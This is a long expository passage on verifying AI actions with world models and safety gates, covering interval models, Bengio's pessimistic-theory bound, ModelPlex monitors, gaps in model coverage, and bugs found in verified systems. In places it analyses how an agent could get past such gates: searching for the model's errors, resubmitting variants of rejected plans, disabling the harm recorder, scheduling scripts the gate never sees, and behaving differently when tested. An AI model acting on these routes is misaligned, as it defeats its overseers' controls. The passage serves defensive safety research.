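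This applies only to what the environment may do. If the model also overstates what the controller can do, for example by giving it stronger brakes than it really has, dangerous situations look recoverable and the proof no longer applies to the real system.

Allowing for more possible behaviour in the model causes more false refusals. Suppose a car needs 2 seconds to pass a person who is standing 4 metres from its path. A model in which people walk at no more than 1.5 metres a second predicts that the person can cover 3 metres, so the gate lets the car pass. But people can run, and if the model allows for 5 metres a second, the gate must stop the car from passing anyone within 10 metres at its current speed, which on a city street is nearly everybody. Allowing for a sprinter at 10 metres a second doubles that distance to 20 metres. Each increase protects against a rarer event and slows the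 car around more people who would have stayed where they were.

Some overblocking is unavoidable for mathematical reasons. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string and a guard that must block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one. The paper proves that a computer program can do both only if an algorithm can decide, for every output, whether it breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. The classic examples are policies about what a program will eventually do when run, which are the kind a gate for coding agents would need. A guard that blocks everything forbidden under such a policy must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. The theorem doesn't establish how often those harmless outputs would come up in practice, so it doesn't show that such guards are useless.

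An over-approximation must also cover everything that can really happen, and the verifier can't check whether it does. If the model caps running speed at 5 metres a second, the proof gives no protection when a faster runner appears. Engineers can choose more generous limits, but each increase makes the verifier refuse more actions.

### Interval models

A middle course is to keep probabilities in the model but state them as ranges. An *interval* Markov model gives a lower and an upper limit for the chance of moving from one state to another, instead of the single number in an ordinary Markov model. A *robust* Markov model is more general and gives a set of possible distributions for each state and action. The verifier works backwards from the last step, and in each state it gives the most dangerous outcomes as much probability as the limits allow. This gives an upper bound on the risk that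 holds for every model within the ranges.

The width of a range can depend on the amount of evidence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut with a high expected reward. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

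Suppose the robot has made 3,000 trips along the corridor and 20 through the shortcut, all without a collision. A model that uses observed frequencies would estimate both risks at zero, so a gate with a 1 per cent limit would approve both routes. If the model gave ranges at 95 per cent confidence instead, the range for the shortcut would extend from 0 to 14 per cent, because 20 safe trips in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time even if the risk per trip were 14 per cent. The range for the corridor would extend only to 0.1 per cent, so the gate would approve the corridor and refuse the shortcut.

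Unlike a refusal caused by a fixed worst case, this one can end. After 299 trips without a collision, the upper limit on the shortcut's collision risk falls below 1 per cent. Someone has to supervise those trips, because the gate won't allow the robot to make them alone.

Interval models give a weaker guarantee than over-approximations because their ranges are only probably right. If a model has 1,000 ranges, each at 95 per cent confidence, about 50 may miss the true value. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them, a cautious designer would require 99.995 per cent confidence in each, which more than triples the corridor's upper limit, to about 0.3 per cent. The ranges also assume that future trips resemble past ones, so a new shift pattern for the forklifts could make them wrong.

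The calculation can also be too pessimistic. The usual algorithms use the worst value for each state separately, even when a single unknown cause, such as the number of forklifts on duty, affects many states and couldn't take the worst value for all of them at once.

*Foundation World Models* points to a related method, safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a change in the agent's behaviour only if it is an improvement under every model. So far these methods need a lot of data and don't scale to large, general environments. Estimates of a model's error also go out of date when the agent's behaviour changes, because the agent starts to reach states where nobody measured the error.

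### When a search selects the model's mistakes

A model's average error rate is a poor guide to its errors on the actions that an AI system proposes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 available actions are harmful, and the model judges every action correctly except for one harmful action, which it approves. Its accuracy is 99.99 per cent.

The gate approves 9,901 actions, one of which is harmful. A system that chose among them at random would pick the harmful one once in 9,901 choices on average, but a search that happens to favour it would pick it every time.

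An action the model wrongly approves could plausibly be the one the agent prefers, because safety rules often forbid things that would be useful for the task. An agent told to free disk space gains most by deleting the largest files, and a backup is often among the largest. If the model correctly blocks 99 ways of deleting backups and misses one, the missed one may well get the best score of all the actions the gate has approved.

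Even random errors in the model can weaken the guarantee if the system proposes the action with the lowest estimated risk, because this favours actions whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose 100 actions each carry a 5 per cent risk, and the model's estimates are right on average but typically miss by 1.5 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 1.2 per cent, so the proposed action will pass a gate with a limit of 2 per cent, although its risk is still 5 per cent. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* describes the same tendency in learned world models, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

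An agent that receives the gate's verdicts can also keep submitting variants of a rejected plan. If each harmful variant has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing, 100 variants give a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes.

The bound (1 − *e*)ⁿ requires *e* to hold for the actions the system chooses, in the situations its earlier choices have led to. A test on recorded data instead measures the error on the recorded actions and situations. Engineers can measure the error on the system's own proposals, but they have to repeat the measurement whenever the system changes, and a stronger search may find mistakes in the model that a weaker one missed.

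If the model is a true over-approximation, the check approves no harmful action, so no search, however strong, can find one among the approved actions. This is the best reason to accept the check's false refusals when a capable but untrusted AI system proposes the actions.

### Judging by the most pessimistic plausible theory

Nobody can write down a useful over-approximation of most of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping many models, which they call theories, and judging each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. That member may lose a vote, so the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, which can't be lower than the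 correct member's estimate.

In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others, so each has a weight, its posterior probability given the data. Take the warehouse shortcut again, with three invented theories:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of a collision tonight |
|---|---|---|
| No forklifts use the shortcut | 0.90 | 0 |
| Forklifts occasionally cross it | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| The night shift uses it | 0.02 | 0.30 |

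The weighted average is 0.76 per cent, so a gate that uses the average and has a limit of 1 per cent approves the trip. The most pessimistic theory puts the risk at 30 per cent. Whether the gate should consider that estimate depends on which theories count as plausible, and Bengio and colleagues set this with a number α between 0 and 1. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is 0.1, only the first theory is kept and the gate approves the trip. If α is 0.05, the second is also kept, and the gate refuses because that theory's estimate of 2 per cent exceeds the limit. If α is 0.01, all three are kept and the gate uses the estimate of 30 per cent.

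The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the theories kept is never lower than the true theory's, provided α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. When the data come from the true theory, Bayesian updating does not raise the inverse of its weight on average. The chance that the inverse ever grows twentyfold is therefore at most 1 in 20, for the same reason that nobody can expect to profit from holding a share whose price doesn't rise on average. Likewise, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting value. This is more than α, so the true theory is always among those kept.

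The bound doesn't require the observations to be independent, which is important because an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions. A simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source is that, from some point on, the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm will predict at least as much harm as the true theory. But we can't tell from this result when that point comes.

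Both results assume that the list of theories includes the true one, with a prior weight above zero. This is reasonable for a slot machine, but for a city or a computer network it would require the list to already include a complete and correct theory of the whole system. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data.

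The experiment uses a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known subset of ten features, and its average reward is the number of those features that count. Which features count is unknown, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion, so profit conflicts with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 pulls, and the agent played 10,000 games under each kind of gate.

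With α near 0, the gate rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a gate that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

At the settings where the agent could earn something, the proof gave little or no assurance, and pessimism had no clear advantage over averaging. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95 per cent guarantee needs an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the agent can do hardly anything at values that low. Even a gate that was given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk end in an explosion 93 per cent of the time.

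Another measurement shows how averages can mislead. At high values of α, the gate overestimated the risk of most actions, as a cautious gate should, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent. The overestimates were mainly for less dangerous actions.

The method can help stop an AI from disabling the system that records harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and a rival predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recorder works, both predict the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. A gate that used only the best-supported theory might choose the rival and approve disabling the recorder. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the set, and the gate can refuse the first attempt if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

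### LawZero's later design

Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, is developing these ideas under the name Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a gate for other AI systems, including powerful agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and reject the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It could also refuse any query whose premise it rates as practically impossible, because probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined.

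*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. A trained Predictor now estimates the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories, instead of looking for the most pessimistic plausible theory. The gate withholds an output if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. A threshold of log 2, for instance, blocks any output that would at least double the odds, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from a 10 per cent risk to an 18 per cent risk.

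Unlike the pessimistic bound of 2024, the main theorem limits the probability that training will produce a Predictor whose guarded use is dangerous. This probability is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because causing a large-scale harm would take many errors in the same direction and training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each necessary error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as a rough illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence, and acknowledge that neither the share nor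 the factor can be calculated directly in practice.

The argument gives reason to expect that the Predictor won't itself develop a plan to cause harm, but it gives much less protection against an agent that searches for the Predictor's mistakes. The paper doesn't cover adversarial queries or harm from honest errors due to a lack of data or computing power. It measures safety against the ideal posterior, which may be wrong about the world. Its accuracy claims also allow the Predictor to be overconfident on rare queries, which a search for mistakes can make common. Outputs that each pass the threshold may together cause serious harm, so a working system would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each output.

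### Comparing the model with observations

If nobody can be sure of the model in advance, the gate can at least keep checking it. ModelPlex, developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon University, links a proof about a model to measurements of the running machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes how it works. Engineers first prove that every state the model can reach from an acceptable start is safe. While the machine runs, a monitor takes two successive measured states and checks whether the model could have moved from one to the other. If it could, the proof covers the new state. Otherwise, the machine's behavior no longer matches the model, so the proof no longer applies and the fallback controller takes over.

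In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) show how to check measurements against a model, using a quantity *x* that changes at the rate *x*² + *x*. If one measurement is 2, the model predicts that *x* will rise, so a next measurement of 3 fits the model but one below 2 does not. Realistic systems require comparing many variables, so ModelPlex automatically derives the monitor's formula from the model, with a proof that passing the check implies safety. Monitors in the Simplex architecture usually check only the controller's decisions, whereas ModelPlex monitors also check whether the physical system still behaves as the model predicts.

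The derived monitor has to act early enough to prevent a crash. It therefore checks whether a car is far enough from the next one to stop at its current speed, not just whether there is still a foot between them.

Imperfect sensors limit what a monitor can detect. The monitor must accept any pair of readings consistent with the model within the allowed measurement error, so it can miss small departures from the model. It also can't measure some quantities, such as how far a wheel slips from the commanded speed, and has to infer them from other measurements.

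A monitor can block a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect a wrong assumption about the environment only afterwards. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, which involves two aircraft, the pilot may fly straight if an inequality that ensures safety holds, and must otherwise circle. If the control software chooses to fly straight when the inequality doesn't hold, the monitor can discard the command before it reaches the aircraft's controls. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback controller can always recover from errors of this kind. But the model also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. If it turns, there is no command to discard, and the monitor detects the turn only after the aircraft has moved. For this case, they prove that the fallback controller would have kept the system safe if it had acted from the last state that fitted the model. By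 the time the monitor raises the alarm, the system has already left that state.

A monitor can detect an error in the model quickly and still be too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a car's model predicts that it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, but the road is icy and it can brake at only 2. At 20 metres a second, the predicted stopping distance is about 33 metres, so the gate lets the car continue until it is 40 metres from an obstacle. The car then brakes, and the monitor detects the difference within a tenth of a second. By then the car has travelled 2 metres and needs another 98 to stop, but the obstacle is 38 metres away. The car hits it at about 15 metres a second.

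The alarm could have come earlier if something had tested the assumption before the car relied on it. A thermometer might have warned of ice, or the car could have tested its grip by braking gently on an empty stretch of road. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitor for self-driving cars. It checks whether the car is still in the conditions its model assumes and switches to a backup before those conditions become dangerous. This works for assumptions that someone thought to test and whose failure shows up in measurements before it matters.

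Some actions do all their harm in a single step. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong address, or deletes a folder that turns out to be a link to the only backup, may produce no unusual observation until the harm is done. A monitor that compared the disk before and after the deletion would detect the model's error, but too late to save the backup.

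## What the model leaves out, and whether trust has only been moved

A monitor can compare a model with reality only on the quantities the model represents. If a harm involves something else, it can occur while every prediction is correct and the monitor raises no alarm. A model's *coverage* is how much of what matters to safety it represents.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the system works. Coverage fails when a model leaves something out without allowing for its effects. The model of the water tank can leave out why people draw water, as long as it allows for every amount they might draw.

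### Four gaps in coverage

The simplest gap is a missing variable. Suppose somebody fits a heater to the 100-litre tank. The gate's model tracks the water flowing in and out but not its temperature, so the gate lets the AI system fill the tank to 98.5 litres with water at 10 °C. The heater then warms the water to 90 °C, which expands it by about 3.6 per cent, to 102 litres. The tank overflows even though the gate added up the inflow correctly.

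A model's prediction can also stop too early. Suppose an agent needs disk space and proposes to switch off the nightly backup. The checker simulates the next hour, finds that every file still has its copy, and approves. A month later the disk fails and the owner loses a month's work. Nobody can simulate a month of computer use in detail, but the checker doesn't have to if the specification also requires the backup schedule to stay on. Like the fallback condition, this requirement replaces a long prediction with a short one and a condition on its final state.

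Other agents cause a different problem because they may not behave as the model predicts. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, points out that a self-driving car that drives safely among people may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. For instance, two cars might move towards the same gap in traffic from opposite sides. If each car's model predicts that the other driver will brake, as a person usually would, both gates approve the move and the cars collide. Road tests with only one such car would never produce this situation.

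Finally, a channel that designers believe is closed may be open. Suppose an agent has no network access, so its world model contains no path from the agent to the internet. When the agent saves a summary of a confidential report in a folder, the model predicts only a harmless local change. But the owner's cloud service copies that folder to an account that other people can read, so the confidential information leaks.

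### Why testing the predictions may not reveal a gap

Suppose engineers test the tank model on 10,000 fillings before anyone installs the heater, and the predicted level is never wrong by more than a tenth of a litre. Let the true next level be f(*x*, *z*, *a*), where *x* is the present level, *z* is the temperature and *a* is the action. If the temperature stays at *z*₀ throughout the tests, a model that ignores temperature can match f(*x*, *z*₀, *a*) for every level and action. Tests at *z*₀ don't show what happens at any other temperature, however many the engineers run.

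If the temperature had varied, some predictions would have been wrong, and the engineers would have learned that something was missing, though not what. Testing can therefore show that a cause is missing, but only if that cause varies during the tests and affects something the engineers measure. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that conditions will change after testing, because powerful AI systems will themselves create new situations.

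A harm that the model leaves out is harder to find. Suppose the AI system keeps the tank lukewarm and nearly full, and bacteria grow in it. If neither the model nor the specification mentions bacteria, there is no prediction about them to check against measurements, and people could fall ill even while the model predicts the water level perfectly for years.

Engineers have to look for missing variables by other means, such as accident records and the knowledge of people who run similar equipment. They can also record more than the model predicts. For example, the method in *Caruca* compares the filesystem before and after each command runs, so it can pick up effects that nobody thought to include in the command's description. It would still miss effects outside the filesystem, such as a message sent over the network.

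### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold in the real world. The world model is only part of it. The table lists the trusted base for checking whether to delete "old-drafts", the folder that might be a link to the only backup. Actuators are whatever carries out an approved action, here the operating system and the deletion program.

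| Part | What a consequence check relies on | What a form check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The deletion program treats links as the model predicts | Every permitted command is harmless in every state that can occur |
| State estimate | "old-drafts" points where the checker believes it does | Nothing |
| Specification | Keeping one intact copy of each file is enough for the owner | The list of permitted commands rules out everything the owner wants to prevent |
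| Verifier | It approves only actions that meet the specification in the model | The filter splits a command into its parts exactly as the computer will |
| Actuators | The computer carries out the approved command and nothing else | The same |
| Gate | The agent has no other way to change the disk | The same |

Where doing nothing is unsafe, the fallback controller belongs on the list as well.

The form check relies on less software and needs no information about the present state, but it relies on a much stronger claim about dynamics, which is false for deletion. If that claim is true, as it nearly is for an agent that can only add proofs to a library, the form check is better because much less can go wrong with it.

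A state estimate can also go out of date. Another program might replace "old-drafts" with a link after the checker looks at it but before the deletion starts, so the checker has to lock the folder or look again at the moment of deletion.

The requirement that nobody can bypass the gate is hard to meet. An agent that is allowed to write files could write a script that deletes files when the computer's scheduler runs it at midnight. A gate that examines only the agent's own commands would miss the deletion, because the scheduler issues it. Designers can close this route by treating any script the agent writes as if the agent had run it, but they have to think of the route first.

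### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Studies of verified software show which parts of a trusted base fail in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even when servers crash or messages arrive late. The designers had written proofs that the systems do this, and a computer had checked every step.

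Fonseca and colleagues read the code and ran it with simulated network and disk faults. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unproved code between the proved code and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
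| Specification | 2 | A test for inconsistent data can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept an incorrect program if something interrupts it |

The bugs in the shim layer all came from assumptions that the proved code relied on but the real system did not satisfy. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's developers assumed that a group of disk operations would either all finish or not happen at all. But a server emptied the old snapshot of its data before saving a new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed data.

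Another bug in Verdi was an error in the state estimate. When a server restarted and couldn't open its snapshot, it treated the snapshot as nonexistent. But opening a file can also fail for a temporary reason, such as too many open files. In that case, the server answered requests as if nothing had happened before the crash.

Some of the bugs came from gaps in what the proofs covered. Verdi's proof did not represent stack memory, the working space a program uses when its functions call one another. A function generated from the proved code ran out of this space when a server that had been offline was more than 500,000 requests behind the others. Two related bugs appeared when a server was behind by fewer requests, about 200 in one case and about 2,500 in the other, so a short test would have missed all three.

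Chapar had a channel that its designers thought was closed. If a message was too large to send, a standard software library kept the beginning in a buffer and could attach it to later messages. The receiving server stored the combined message, which could contain data that no client had sent. Checking the message's format would not have helped, because the format could still be correct.

The specification bug in IronFleet is disputed. Users of such a system generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never understood the specification to include this property, and added a comment to the code saying so. Even if they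 were right, someone who relied on the proof without reading the specification closely could have been badly wrong about what the proof guaranteed.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three prototypes and found a small number of bugs, and they acknowledge that they may have missed others. Still, it is impressive that they found no protocol bugs, because their review of known bugs in mature, unverified systems found many at the protocol level. They also found no bugs in the shim layer of IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components.

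### Bugs in a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one result differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

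One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The proof did not cover CompCert's front end, the part that first processes the source code, and Csmith found six wrong-code bugs there. In one, a program compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1, and the translated program treated −1 as the larger.

Two more bugs came from an omission in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the model did not include this limit, so CompCert generated code that used −44,432, which needs more than 16 bits. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that performs the next step, would reject numbers that did not fit, and it did.

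Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the compiler reorganises a program to make it run faster, in about six years of processor time. Csmith is designed mainly to test this part of a compiler, and it found 49 bugs there in GCC and 75 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, at least for the features that Csmith's programs use. The programs don't include strings or floating-point numbers, for instance.

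After these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover some of the steps that had failed. When CompCert later gained support for a larger integer type, Csmith found several cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error, according to a comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a later blog post by John Regehr, one of the study's co-authors. Such an error is inconvenient, but like a false refusal, it does less harm than a wrong program that looks right.

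In both studies, testers found no system that violated what its proof had established. The remaining faults were in unproved code, in the specifications and tools, and in assumptions about the surrounding system. The proofs removed faults from everywhere else rather than moving them to those places, so engineers had much less code left to search. The parts where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically contain a few hundred lines, and a toolkit they built to test only those parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

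Designers of consequence checks could test their systems in the same way. The toolkit duplicates messages, delays them and makes disk operations fail, to test whether the real system satisfies the proof's assumptions. It also deliberately breaks the program to see whether the specification detects the damage. The equivalent for a gate would be to propose actions known to be harmful and count how many it approves.

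But a world model can be much harder to check than a shim layer. Chapar's designers could have read in the network's manual that UDP can lose messages, but no manual lists everything that pedestrians or other companies' AI systems might do.

### The objection that trust has only been moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, thinks advocates of guaranteed safe AI overlook this difficulty. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Instead of a reason to believe that the AI system is safe, people now need a reason to believe that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking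 directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

He considers verification a valuable part of a portfolio, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. More broadly, he argues that the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality are each a substantial difficulty. IronFleet's missing requirement was in the gap between properties and specification, and Chapar's lost messages were in the gap between program and reality.

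Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can verify a neural network with billions of parameters. This objection doesn't apply to a gate that checks the network's proposals and treats the network as a black box. Gates are still subject to a related warning that a proof assuming exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs, because computers round numbers.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for making AI safe must rely on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Testing relies on the assumption that later conditions will resemble the tests. Threat modelling also depends on a model of the world, even if that model exists only in the heads of the people doing it. They conclude that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

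This reply shows that relying on assumptions doesn't make a consequence check worse than its rivals, but the assumptions may not be equally easy to believe. Someone who keeps an agent on a computer with no network connection and no important files relies on a few assumptions that are easy to inspect. A detailed model of how an office uses its files requires many more.

Writing assumptions down lets other people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of the world model to be open to auditing, or to monitoring while the system runs. The bugs in the verified systems suggest that auditing would help more with false assumptions than with omissions. The published algorithms behind Chapar assumed a reliable network, so an auditor who compared that assumption with the network code could have found the problem quickly. Verdi's proof left out stack memory, so an auditor reading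 a list of its assumptions would have found nothing about memory to question.

A guarantee also doesn't require a perfectly accurate model, since over-approximations and interval models allow for error. This answers the objection that the world is too complicated to predict exactly. It doesn't help with a variable nobody thought of, because people can't set a wide range for a quantity they don't know about.

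Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, as the most worrying scenarios assume, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI system pursuing a plan has an easier task than a checker. The system needs only one plan that works, and it can correct its predictions as it goes. The checker has to recognise the harm in any plan the system might propose, often before the first irreversible step. Even if the system contains an excellent model of the world, that model may be in a form that nobody can inspect or trust. The argument therefore makes it more plausible that accurate models can exist, but gives little reason to expect that a checker will have one.

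### When moving trust is a gain

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but moving it can make it easier. In the tank example, moving trust from the AI system to the model is a clear gain, because the model consists of a few numbers that an engineer can measure in an afternoon. The AI system that controls the valve may have billions of parameters, and nobody can read them to find out when it would cause a flood.

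Work on a world model can also serve many agents. Developers replace agents often, and each new version needs new tests. How a filesystem deletes files changes slowly, so a correct description of the "rm" command remains useful when a new agent arrives. Correcting the errors that people find while supervising one agent also improves the check for the next.

Engineers can test a world model without running the agent. This matters because a capable AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, while a filesystem behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

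These advantages disappear when the model is as complicated as the agent. A large neural network that predicts the effects of actions is no easier to inspect than one that chooses them, and if both learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can. People would then have to establish that the model was trustworthy before using it to check the agent.

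Checking actions against a world model also achieves little if the agent can influence the model. An agent that writes the model or chooses its training data could make its own harmful actions look safe. People can check a model written by an AI system, but then the guarantee depends on their check and on how much of the model they can understand.

A check can make matters worse if people take its approval to cover more than the model does. For example, the owner of a disk might stop making separate backups because a verified gate now protects the files. But the gate protects them only from the agent's deletions, and only in the ways the model covers, whereas the backups also protected them from fire. Song and colleagues say that the guarantee from formal verification holds "given specified assumptions", and that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced AI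 systems will behave.

### An impossibility argument from 2026

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint, goes further than Hatfield-Dodds and argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI system will stay safe. One of its theorems covers practical verifiers, which have limited time and can observe only part of what a system does. For every such verifier that meets a certain condition, there is a changing system that violates the safety property at every stage, yet the verifier certifies it each time.

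The theorem assumes that the system is a program that can receive any whole number as input and must respond acceptably to all of them. One unacceptable response counts as a violation, even if nobody ever enters that number. At each stage, the verifier bases its verdict only on the system's responses to a finite set of inputs. The verifier must also be "faithful", meaning that it certifies the system whenever all the responses it observes are acceptable. In the proof, the system is built using full knowledge of which inputs the verifier will observe.

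The proof from these premises is short. If the verifier tests the inputs from 0 to 100, the system responds acceptably up to 100 and unacceptably from 101 onwards. If the verifier later extends its tests to 200, the system changes to respond acceptably up to 200. It passes every time but always fails on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is valid, but its premises don't cover a verifier that reads the program's code. For example, a proof that a sorting program works covers infinitely many lists without running the program on any of them. Gumbau Mezquita deals with such verifiers separately, using Rice's theorem, which rules out a verifier that decides correctly for every possible program. The theorem does not rule out a gate that wrongly refuses some programs to avoid wrongly approving others.

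The argument also depends on the system being built around known tests. If the verifier instead chooses 1,000 inputs at random and keeps them secret, a system that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 0.004 per cent chance of passing. A system therefore can't reliably pass by behaving well only on the tests. Rarer failures could still go undetected, and the result applies to real use only if the inputs there resemble the random ones.

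A gate checks each action when the agent proposes it, rather than certifying the agent, so the agent can't save its bad behaviour for actions that nobody will check. If the agent rewrites itself, the gate still applies the same test to its proposals, provided the agent can't also rewrite the gate.

A narrow domain may have only finitely many cases. The water-tank game that Alshiekh and colleagues analysed had 602 states, and their algorithm covered all of them. In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can certify any fixed, finite system, although in the worst case the computation would take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that narrow systems that have stopped changing can keep their certificates, and that a shield can avoid the result about self-modification by restricting the changes a system may make. The impossibility argument therefore does not apply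 to a fixed gate on a water tank, but it is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have certified a general, self-modifying agent by testing it.

The preprint also shows that if a verifier never observes a certain input, someone can change the system's response to that input alone without changing the verdict. The same is true of a variable that a gate never measures. In the tank example, a gate that measures only the number of litres gives the same verdict whether the heater is on or off. Engineers can solve this by adding a thermometer, or by never filling the tank above 95 litres, which leaves room for the water to expand at any temperature up to boiling. Both solutions are simple, but only engineers who have considered the heater will know to use them.

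## Aircraft, road vehicles and power grids

Engineers are most likely to know about the heater when people have run and measured the same kind of machine for decades. Aircraft, cars and power grids all have such a history, and engineers have already written programs that predict dangerous outcomes in each. Most of these programs guard against mistakes by human pilots, drivers and operators, but engineers could use the same models to check an AI system's proposals.

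### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes faint in a hard turn, or lose track of height while concentrating on a target, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin's description of its system for preventing them.

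The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) runs in the background while the pilot flies. It uses the aircraft's measured position and motion, and a model of how the aircraft performs, to predict the path of a recovery in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, the program scans a digital map of the terrain around the aircraft's present and projected position. If the aircraft is about to reach the point where the recovery would no longer clear the ground, the system takes over and flies the recovery.

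For a rough estimate of the height needed to recover, suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second. If the roll takes 1 second, the aircraft loses 100 metres during it. About 1 g of the 5 g pull-up offsets gravity, which leaves roughly 40 metres per second squared to bend the flight path into an arc with a radius of 200² / 40 = 1,000 metres. The aircraft loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres as it levels out from 30 degrees. The recovery takes less than 4 seconds and has to start at least 234 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the navigation. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the aircraft would need about 670 metres.

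The check predicts only the recovery, so it needs no model of the pilot and would work the same way if an AI system were flying.

False refusals are a serious problem here because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat branch, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. This is why the recovery starts at the last instant and the pilot can override it. It also means designers can't allow for errors in the model by adding a few hundred metres of margin.

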